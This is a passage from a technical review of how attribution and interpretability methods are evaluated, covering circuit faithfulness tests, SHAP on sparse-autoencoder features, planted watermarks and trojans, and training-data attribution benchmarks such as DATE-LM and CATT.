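In the first experiment, they replaced between one component and 75% of the components in each known or published circuit with components from outside it. They used no circuit-finding method, so any misranking came from the evaluation. The next table shows how often pairs of edited circuits were misranked on the published tasks. The figures in parentheses show the preferred circuit's average loss on behaviour, in percentage points, across the misranked pairs.

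| Task | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a span of years and must give an end year later than the start year. The behavioural measure is the share of valid end years rather than agreement with the model. Zero replacement ranked the worse circuit higher in more than half of the pairs, about the error rate of random choice. On the indirect-object task, however, mean replacement misranked more pairs than zero replacement did.

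The second experiment used circuits from four automatic methods and compared only circuits that the same method had found for the same task. On the published tasks, even with resampled activations, faithfulness was higher for the worse circuit in 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP (another method that learns which edges to keep), 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Most of these errors were small. Geng and colleagues ran each prompt with three different sources of resampled activations, and the average loss was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. For a task with one answer per prompt, that is about three to six answers out of 300. Many of the circuits were probably about equally good, and some of the misrankings may be noise.

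The behavioural measure uses resampled activations, so it isn't a neutral way to compare the three replacements. When faithfulness with zeros disagrees with behaviour under resampling, the experiment alone cannot show which is wrong, and someone who prefers the mean could base a behavioural measure on means instead. The InterpBench models offer some independent evidence. On one of them, an edited circuit scored better than the known one under zero replacement in 71.7% of comparisons, yet these higher-scoring edited circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The model was trained to contain the known circuit, so the behavioural measure is unlikely to be at fault for that result.

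Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in the circuit receive replaced inputs, which affects some circuits more than others. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment whose behaviour differed by at least half a percentage point and whose misranking persisted on new prompts. They then restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

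This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors. But the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and many pairs were close, so some reversals would be likely even if the restored signals had no special role. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it reverses rankings in general. Geng and colleagues note that restoration cannot replace the usual test, because the original signals may give the circuit information it could not have computed itself.

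### The size and direction of an effect

A method can correctly estimate how strongly a component affects the output but get the direction of the effect wrong. In the MIB results for Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task, EAP had a CPR of 0.26, no better than random, but a respectable CMD of 0.15. CPR depends on the signs of the scores, while MIB selects circuits for CMD using only their magnitudes. EAP may therefore have estimated the sizes of the effects fairly well but often got their direction wrong.

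Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested size and direction separately. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number, called a feature, stands for a recognisable concept. The autoencoder had 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. They trained classifiers on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's decision.

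To check the scores, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 small, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences, and the measured effects.

| Classifier | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
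| Linear | Classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effects, and their correlations with the effects' direction were not statistically distinguishable from zero. For GPT-2 small, the rankings from SHAP and two gradient methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, so agreement between methods was weak evidence that they were right.

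Part of the failure on direction follows from the averaging. For a linear classifier, the averaged SHAP score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar{x}_j-\mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the classifier's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the 2,000 test sentences and $\mu_j$ is its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference in parentheses is mostly chance, and so is its sign. Multiplying by it can scramble the information about direction that the weight contains, which would explain why the weights alone did much better.

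Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but they predicted the direction of the effects only slightly better. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features that were active in a sentence, the correlation between that sentence's SHAP scores and the direction of the effects averaged 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network. For the neural network, the averaged scores predicted the size of the effects better, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.08 for the sentence scores.

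The experiment also compares SHAP scores for one system, the classifier, with the effects of interventions on another, GPT-2 small. A feature may help the classifier recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 small doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". An accurate score for the classifier would then look like an error. The scores and effects also come from one layer of one small model on one task, so the correlations may not hold for sparse-autoencoder features in general.

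## Tests whose right answer is built in

Removal, retraining and patching all measure an effect and compare attribution scores with it, so a poor measurement can make good scores look bad. Evaluators can instead plant the cause of a model's behaviour and check whether an attribution method finds it.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a network that detects cancer in X-ray images. Some of the images come from a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner. That centre sees many more cancer cases than a general hospital, so the network may learn to look for the timestamp. To test whether attribution would reveal this, Zhou and colleagues add a clue of their own to the images. A network could still ignore the clue and look for tumours, so they also make the original content of the images less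 useful for the prediction.

### Forcing a model to use an inserted feature

With two classes, the procedure has four steps.

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content now has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. At $r=0.5$ the labels are coin flips.
2. Insert a feature that predicts the new labels, such as a watermark on every image whose new label is positive.
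3. Train a model and measure its accuracy on new images altered in the same way. Accuracy above the limit means that the model uses the watermark.
4. Compute the share of the attribution that falls on the region $F$ where the watermark can appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $D$ is the number of features. If the labels are coin flips and the model is nearly perfect, the share should be close to 100%.

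A model that ignores the watermark could exceed the limit by luck, but this is very unlikely. With coin-flip labels and 200 test images, its chance of getting 190 right is less than one in $10^{43}$.

The region $F$ has to include every place where an insertion could have been. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network may use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. For a negative image, a faithful map would then highlight the empty top edge, and a test that counted only the visible watermark as correct would score the map as wrong.

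Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, using watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue as the inserted features. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, but it put an average of only 69% of its attribution in the right region when that region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from random scores. SHAP also did worse on fainter watermarks, which are the ones a developer looking for hidden artefacts needs the most help finding.

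The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they may mislead people about the reason for a negative answer. Xie and Al-Moubayed found a similar gap with pairs of sentences that differed in a known way. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.79 at locating sentiment they had inserted and 0.52 at locating sentiment they had deleted.

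For $r$ above 0.5, a network can use both the watermark and the bird. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the Shapley value would give the watermark at least $1.5-r$ of the credit for a near-perfect network's accuracy, or at least 70% if 80% of the labels are unchanged. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its scores for the other insertions showed no such trend. The comparison is inexact, because SHAP divides the credit for a single prediction and the calculation divides the credit for accuracy.

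A similar test used beer reviews with random labels. Every "a", "an" and "the" was changed to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used these words. Attention weights control how much each position contributes to the network's final decision. The articles received only 8.6% of the total weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. One likely reason is that earlier layers had already passed information between neighbouring words, so attention to "beer" could carry information about the article before it.

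### Networks with weights set by hand

High accuracy shows that a network uses the watermark, but not which parts of it. In an extreme example from *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on just two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and another at the edge, and the other had two circles in similar positions. The network classified both images correctly. When shown the objects separately, it always classified the edge objects correctly but did no better than chance on the central ones. An attribution map that correctly ignored the centre would therefore have lost marks against an answer key that listed both objects.

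Their solution is to set the network's weights by hand. The network names the most common of several target colours in an image. Its basic part detects whether a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the result is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two such detectors gives one that responds to a single number, $I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x))$. A pixel has the target colour $(R,G,B)$ if all three of its values match:

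$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\bigr)$$

Later layers count the matching pixels, so every pixel of the chosen colour supports the answer equally. Pixels of the other target colours are evidence against it, and the background has no effect.

Integrated Gradients failed the test with a black baseline but passed with one that matched the true background colour, which was slightly lighter. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that supported the answer with those that counted against it. LIME's result depended on the software that divided the image into segments.

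Zhang, Li and colleagues also used the network to evaluate other tests. They ranked the attribution methods by how well each matched the known answer, then compared this ranking with those from insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which resembles faithfulness correlation. They did this for the plain network and for a version that behaves erratically when given an unfamiliar colour.

| Test | Rank correlation, plain network | Rank correlation, erratic network |
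|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This supports the concern that out-of-distribution inputs distort removal tests. The size of the distortion may differ in trained networks, since the researchers designed the erratic behaviour themselves. Insertion agreed only moderately with the known answer even on the plain network, so unfamiliar inputs can't be its only problem.

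A method that fails on a hand-built network is not reliable for every network, but it may still work on trained networks, which look very different inside. InterpBench offers a compromise for component attribution, with networks trained to contain a known circuit.

### Trojan triggers

A trojan is a planted flaw that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. For four of them, they pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. One of the pictures, a smiley face, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Because the picture causes the wrong answer, an attribution map for that answer should highlight the picture.

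Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods by correlating their maps with the patch's position, and most had trouble beating a simple edge detector. When they instead measured the average distance between the map and the patch's true outline, most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map.

A map can score worse than a blank one and still show clearly where the patch is. The patch covers about 8% of the image, so a blank map has an average error of 0.08. A map that gives the patch a perfect score of 1 and everything else a score of 0.1 has a higher error, 0.09, although anyone looking at it would see the patch immediately. A map that highlights one pixel of the patch and nothing else would beat the blank map. The result therefore shows that the maps contain a lot of background noise, but not that they are useless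 for finding triggers.

The test also gives attribution methods a large advantage, because it supplies images that contain the trigger. A developer who doesn't know about a trojan may have no such images, and an attribution map can only highlight what is in the image.

### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact from a corpus

For training data attribution, Sindlinger and colleagues take something out of the data instead of putting something in. Their test has three steps.

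1. Isolate: remove the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact from the corpus.
2. Verify: train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Recover: use influence functions to rank training sentences for each of these questions, and count how many of the top ten contain the pattern or fact.

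They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Corpus, a collection of freely usable text. For the facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested four grammatical patterns:

- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
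- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Wh-islands, a restriction on word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

Each fact links two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. A model has learned a fact if it ranks the right answer first in three differently worded sentences. The next table shows results for the largest Common Corpus model and the Wikipedia model. Random guessing would score 50% on the grammatical patterns and close to zero on the facts. The last two columns show what share of the top ten sentences contained the pattern or fact.

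| Pattern or fact | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Questions kept | Best influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 30% | 100% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 51% | lower |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 86% | lower |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 50% | about the same |
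| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 601 | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 3,221 | 26% | lower |

Together, the sentences removed for all the Common Corpus facts made up 0.61% of that corpus, so 35% is far better than chance. Of the three influence functions, K-FAC approximates the matrix $H$ most carefully, and it did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar did best on the facts, and GradSim, which only compares gradients, did worst overall.

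BM25's perfect score on reflexives is little evidence that it measures influence. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their score for the correct test sentence minus their score for the incorrect one. With BM25, only the words that differ between the two test sentences, such as "himself" and "herself", affect this ranking. The filter for reflexives also matched these words, so nearly any sentence that BM25 found this way would count as correct. BM25 did worse on facts because it matched only the answer and ignored the other name in the statement. It did much better when they ranked sentences by their score for the correct statement alone.

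Influence functions also relied on subtracting the score for the incorrect sentence. Without this step, K-FAC found far fewer relevant sentences for reflexives and negative polarity items. Someone tracing a model's output may not know the correct answer or have a matching incorrect one, so these figures are probably optimistic for ordinary use.

### The other "influential" sentences

Most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern were still related to it. For example, a top-ranked sentence for "The boy hurt himself" might be "The boy hurt his knee". For negative polarity items, some sentences contained only a negation and others contained only a word like "anymore".

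The results for facts were less encouraging. For the Wikipedia model, 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both names and 66% contained only one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on having scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives more weight to a name in a very short sentence. A few top-ranked sentences contained neither name, only the wording of the relation, such as "capital of".

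The model may have learned from some of these sentences. Single names are much more common than pairs, and a model can answer some questions by preferring a common name. But Sindlinger and colleagues did not check this by removing sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" and retraining.

The answer key also contains errors. In a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences that the wh-island filter picked out were real examples, and the filter missed 38% of the real ones. The test would wrongly penalize an influence function for finding one of the missed sentences.

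Chance may affect which questions Sindlinger and colleagues kept, since they trained each model only once and gave the full and filtered models their data in different orders. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 facts but gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. They attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the corpus, the model can correctly answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Randomness in training could explain other gains, as well as some of the losses. Chance is less of a concern for the quantifier questions, with 69 losses and one gain. Training several models of each kind would help, but reproducing the existing experiments already takes about 730 GPU-hours.

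### Objections to artificial answers

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Zhou and colleagues checked an earlier test in which a network distinguished dogs from birds, with a different background for each. The test was scored on the assumption that the network used only the background, but they found that a network trained on these images could succeed using either the animal or the background alone. Their coin-flip labels rule out this ambiguity. Another remedy is to check the trained model directly. Sarpong and Commey describe a test by Bastings and colleagues that inserts shortcut words into texts and confirms that the model relies on them before scoring any attribution method.

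A model can also rely on a shortcut only partly. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how often a shortcut is available in training, from 0% to 100% of the time, and measures the model's dependence on it by comparing accuracy with and without the shortcut. As dependence grows, attribution scores for the real content should shrink. For the paper's own attribution method, the correlation between the accuracy gap and those scores was 0.85 on one data set and 0.82 on another. The test is fairly easy, because any scores that decline steadily as the shortcut becomes more common would do well.

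A deeper disagreement is about what counts as the right answer. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the labels in the data from the features that influence a particular model. The two can differ because, as Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, training does not guarantee that a model uses every informative feature. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a case where the importance scores built into artificial data disagree with the trained model's decisions, so an attribution method that described the model correctly would fail the test.

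Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore derive the answer from the trained model. They extend FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with separate parts such as beaks and wings. The importance of part $S_j$ is the change in output when the experimenter draws the same bird without it:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

The result is a clean picture of a bird without wings instead of a photograph with a grey patch, which avoids most of the problems with replacement values. But the procedure still removes one part at a time, so it can miss redundant parts, and it gives occlusion an advantage because occlusion uses the same formula.

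For training data, the corresponding difficulty is indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus and found that models still learned the construction from related phrases. Oba and colleagues, however, found that models did not learn the grammar of invented words from indirect examples. Verification by retraining deals with indirect evidence by dropping the questions that the filtered model can still answer. The largest Common Corpus model had learned 113 of the 601 facts, and this rule excluded 61 of them, so the test does not measure how well influence functions explain those 61.

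Artificial cases may also be too easy or too strange. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, so a method that finds them could still miss a subtler flaw. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) acknowledges a trade-off between using realistic data and knowing the right answer. Failing an easy test is therefore usually more informative than passing it, unless something peculiar to the artificial set-up caused the failure.

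Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before analysing a real model, by training models that are certain to use a known feature and checking that the planned attribution method highlights it. Using the same architecture and similar data as the real model would make the result more relevant. The inserted feature should also resemble the suspected flaw, since in their experiments a method that succeeded with a watermark did not always succeed with a change in brightness.

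## Benchmarks based on a practical task

Someone cleaning a data set may not need to know the exact effect of every example on the model, as long as the scores lead to the bad ones. Task-specific benchmarks test this kind of usefulness. Most of them concern training data, and there are four usual jobs:

- Finding mislabelled examples: the experimenter gives some training examples wrong labels, ranks all the examples by score and counts how many of the wrong ones are near the top.
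- Selecting training data: the experimenter trains a model on the examples with the highest scores for a target task and measures its accuracy on that task.
- Filtering toxic data: the experimenter hides a few unsafe conversations among thousands of harmless ones and checks whether the method ranks them first.
- Tracing facts: the method has to find the documents that support a fact the model has learned.

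Methods that score a network's internal components are usually tested on pruning. The experimenter removes the lowest-scoring components and measures how much accuracy the smaller network keeps. This tests whether a method recognises dispensable components, but shows little about how well it ranks the important ones. A network may also use two redundant components but still work when one is removed. A low score for that component helps with pruning, even if it is misleading as an explanation.

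### The case for task benchmarks

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, argue that matching the results of retraining is not enough to show that a method is useful for a particular application. They also object to the amount of computation retraining requires. Fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B on their toxicity data took about 24 GPU-hours. If training on half the data takes half as long, LDS with 100 half-size subsets and five seeds per subset would need about 6,000 GPU-hours. The filtering task needs only one trained model, and computing each method's scores took eight or nine GPU-hours. Jiao and colleagues also publish their trained models, so other researchers can skip the training.

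Their benchmark, DATE-LM, has the same three stages for every task.

1. The attribution method scores each training example for its influence on a set of reference examples, such as questions from the target test.
2. A fixed rule selects a subset of the training data, usually the examples with the highest scores.
3. The benchmark compares the subset with known labels, or trains a model on it and tests the model.

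To test a new attribution method on DATE-LM, a researcher supplies only the scores, so differences in results between methods are more likely to come from the scores than from the rest of the set-up. DATE-LM also includes simpler methods that do not estimate an example's effect on the model, such as BM25 and Rep-Sim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

### Selecting training data

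For the pre-training task, Jiao and colleagues took an early and a later version of a one-billion-parameter model. They trained each further on 100,000 passages selected from a million web passages, then averaged its accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. Grad-Sim compares the gradients of training and reference examples. MATES trains a small model to predict each passage's influence. The classifier in the last row rates how educational a text is.

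| Selection method | Early model | Later model | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73% | 49.83% | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49% | 50.26% | 1× |
| Rep-Sim | 47.54% | 50.23% | 4.3× |
| Grad-Sim | 47.56% | 50.26% | 11× |
| MATES | 47.76% | 50.13% | 1.13× |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.73% | 50.63% | 1.07× |

Repeating a run with another seed changed the average by up to 0.1 points, and every method beat random selection by more than that. But keyword matching did as well as Grad-Sim with an eleventh of the computation. The classifier, which uses neither the model nor the reference examples, nearly tied for first place on the early model and came first on the later one. A well-written, informative passage probably helps almost any model, and a method can find such passages without information about what this model needs. These runs lasted only 200 steps, and Jiao and colleagues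 expect methods that use the model to have a larger advantage over a long training run, where they can adapt as the model changes.

The reference examples came from LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage and was not one of the seven final tests. A method could therefore estimate influence on LAMBADA correctly and still get a mediocre result. The fine-tuning task avoids this mismatch by taking the reference examples from the target test. The methods selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, and the target tests were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and BBH (reasoning).

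| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2% | 59.6% | 65.6% | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5% | 60.2% | 62.5% | 1× |
| Rep-Sim | 61.2% | 59.2% | 65.9% | 6× |
| RDS+ (Rep-Sim averaged over all tokens) | 62.4% | 59.6% | 66.9% | 6× |
| Grad-Sim | 58.4% | 57.8% | 65.5% | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 11× |

LESS is a version of Grad-Sim that rescales the gradients in the way the training algorithm does. Both gradient methods scored below the average of the three random selections on all three tests. Several of these gaps are smaller than the spread among the random selections, which was 1.0 to 1.5 points, so it is safer to conclude that the gradient methods showed no benefit than that they did harm.

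The task tests the scores together with a rule for turning them into a set, so a poor selection does not prove that the individual scores were wrong. The 10,000 highest-scoring examples may be so similar that each could be useful alone but add little to the rest.

### Filtering toxic examples

For the filtering task, Jiao and colleagues mixed 10,000 harmless conversations with fewer than 100 unsafe ones, using three sources of unsafe data in turn. They measured success by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision going down the ranking. A ranking that puts all the unsafe examples first scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.01 or less.

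They then made the task harder by adding 66 to 121 safe refusals, which are conversations where the user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. Developers often include such examples to make a model safer, so a filter should leave them in. The table shows the average AUPRC over the three sources. WildGuard and Llama Guard are language models trained to recognise unsafe text.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
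|---|---|---|
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC, Pythia-1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Rep-Sim, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Based on the first column alone, Rep-Sim would be the best choice on the larger model, but it did worse than both classifiers when the data included refusals. The attribution methods ranked many refusals among the most toxic examples, probably because refusals share the topic and style of the unsafe conversations. This looks like a real error in attribution. Training on refusals should make a model less likely to comply with harmful requests, so a method that correctly measured influence on unsafe replies should give most refusals negative scores.

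To test whether removing the unsafe examples a method finds makes a model safer, Jiao and colleagues removed the top 30 examples from each of four rankings of the data without refusals, retrained the model each time and had GPT-4o judge its replies. In all nine combinations of three models and three sources of unsafe data, filtering with LESS led to fewer fully unsafe replies than filtering with WildGuard, although WildGuard was the better detector on average. LESS may have found the examples that do the most damage.

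However, the retraining results are noisy. Pythia-1B trained on all the data gave fully unsafe replies to 38.7% of the prompts from JailbreakBench, one of the three sources. After filtering, the figure rose to between 42% and 48% for all four methods. LESS had ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly in this case, so removing 30 of them is unlikely to have made the model less safe. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds of generating replies, but this does not remove the randomness of training.

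In the main test by Jiao and colleagues, the reference examples are unsafe replies from the same source as the hidden ones. They also tried using Pythia-1B's own unsafe replies as references, which is closer to what a developer would want to investigate. The AUPRC of LESS then fell from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench and from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-response, which is no better than random ranking. They attribute the drop to noise in the gradients and keep the cleaner references so that every method is tested on the same targets. This is a sensible choice for a benchmark, but a high score then shows only that a method can find more examples like a known bad one, not that it can explain why the model wrote a particular bad reply.

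### Why fact-tracing benchmarks disagree about keyword search

In fact tracing, BM25 scores far above gradient methods on some benchmarks and below them on others. Jiao and colleagues reproduced both outcomes with the same models. The older benchmark, FTRACE, which Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2022, counts a document as correct if it states the fact being traced. Such a document usually shares several words with the query. For example, searching for the words in "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" easily finds "Warsaw is the capital of Poland".

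To remove this advantage, Jiao and colleagues altered part of the training data. They chose 20 names and gave each a fixed replacement, such as Google for Microsoft, in half of the training examples where it was the answer. They then collected new questions to which the trained model reliably gave the replacement name. In one case, an altered example gives Canada instead of Italy as the origin of caciocavallo, a cheese. The model then answers "Canada" when asked where the businessman Pietro Ferrero died, although the two texts have almost nothing in common except the answer.

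The next table shows the share of the correct examples that each method placed in its top 50. Grad-Dot is like Grad-Sim, except that it does not scale the gradients to the same length.

| Method | FTRACE: Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Altered names: Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
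| Grad-Dot | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

With altered names, most gradient methods beat BM25, but they did not always beat Rep-Sim. On the largest model, Rep-Sim matched Grad-Sim, and Grad-Dot did worse than BM25.

The altered names change the task as well as the wording. FTRACE tests whether a method can find documents that state a fact. No document in the new test states where Ferrero died, so the method has to find the examples that taught the model a systematic mistake. Keyword search is poorly suited to that, so its low score is no reason to avoid it when looking for the source of a statement.

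### Changing one property at a time

FTRACE and the altered-name test differ in their documents, queries and type of fact, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of shared wording. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* therefore introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which builds many versions of a training set and varies one property at a time. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, learns 50 invented functions, each of which returns a fixed value for any number. For instance, f7 always returns v7. Both f7 and v7 are new tokens, so the model can only have learned the connection from the documents about f7.

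Each document describes one function in about 140 words, as a tutorial, a test file or another kind of text. The query is a phrase such as "The output of f7(34) is", and no document about f7 uses this wording. The researchers varied the number of documents per function from 1 to 50. In another version, they added an equal number of distractors, which are one-line texts such as "The output of g7(34) is v7". Each distractor has the same wording as the query and gives the same answer, but concerns a different function.

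The table shows recall, here the share of a function's $N$ documents that appear in the method's top $N$. TRAK normally compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, while the wide version keeps 126,976.

| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | Range with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89–1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.01–0.18 |
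| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Wide TRAK | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.00–0.01 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per function rose to 50, and with distractors it was close to zero throughout. Since large corpora repeat most facts many times, success with one document per fact is a poor predictor of performance on real data. BM25 did well because a function's name appears only in the query and in that function's documents.

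Increasing the number of documents also reduced how often the model saw each one, which may itself affect the gradients. Without distractors, every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times when there was one per function and only four times when there were 50. Ranking distractors highly may also be partly justified, because they may make the model more likely to give the right answer. They are the only texts with the exact wording of the query, and they end in that answer. Retraining the model without them would show how much they affect its answer.

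### Evidence diluted across a document

To find out why the gradient methods missed the right documents, the researchers looked at the scores of individual tokens. A document's loss is the average loss over its tokens, so its attribution score is also an average over them. In a document about f7, the few tokens that state the answer contain most of the evidence, but the average also includes hundreds of other tokens.

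The usual loss makes this worse. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

After training, the model assigns "v7" a probability $p$ close to 1 in these documents, so $1-p$ is close to zero and the token that states the fact gets a score near zero.

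Suppose 2 of a document's 250 tokens state the answer. With log-odds, each of these scores 10, and the other 248 get random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evidence adds up to 20, and the noise typically adds up to about 16 in either direction. If the model gives each answer token a probability of 0.99 and each of the others 0.5, cross-entropy shrinks the evidence to 0.2 but the noise only to about 8, so the evidence is too small to detect.

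The proposed fix computes document gradients from the log-odds and averages only the highest token scores, usually the top ten. In the invented example, this gives about 3.8 for the relevant document and 2.2 for an irrelevant one, with little random variation. In one of the actual experiments with distractors, Grad-Dot had a recall of 0.01. The top-ten rule alone raised this to 0.30, log-odds alone to 0.35, and the two together to 1.00. For six methods, the combination raised average recall across all the CATT tasks by 35 to 72 percentage points.

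The trouble with distractors seems to come partly from their length. They have about 12 tokens, compared with roughly 240 for the other documents, and averaging over all tokens favours short texts. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised Grad-Dot's average recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar preference for short fragments when they traced facts in Wikipedia.

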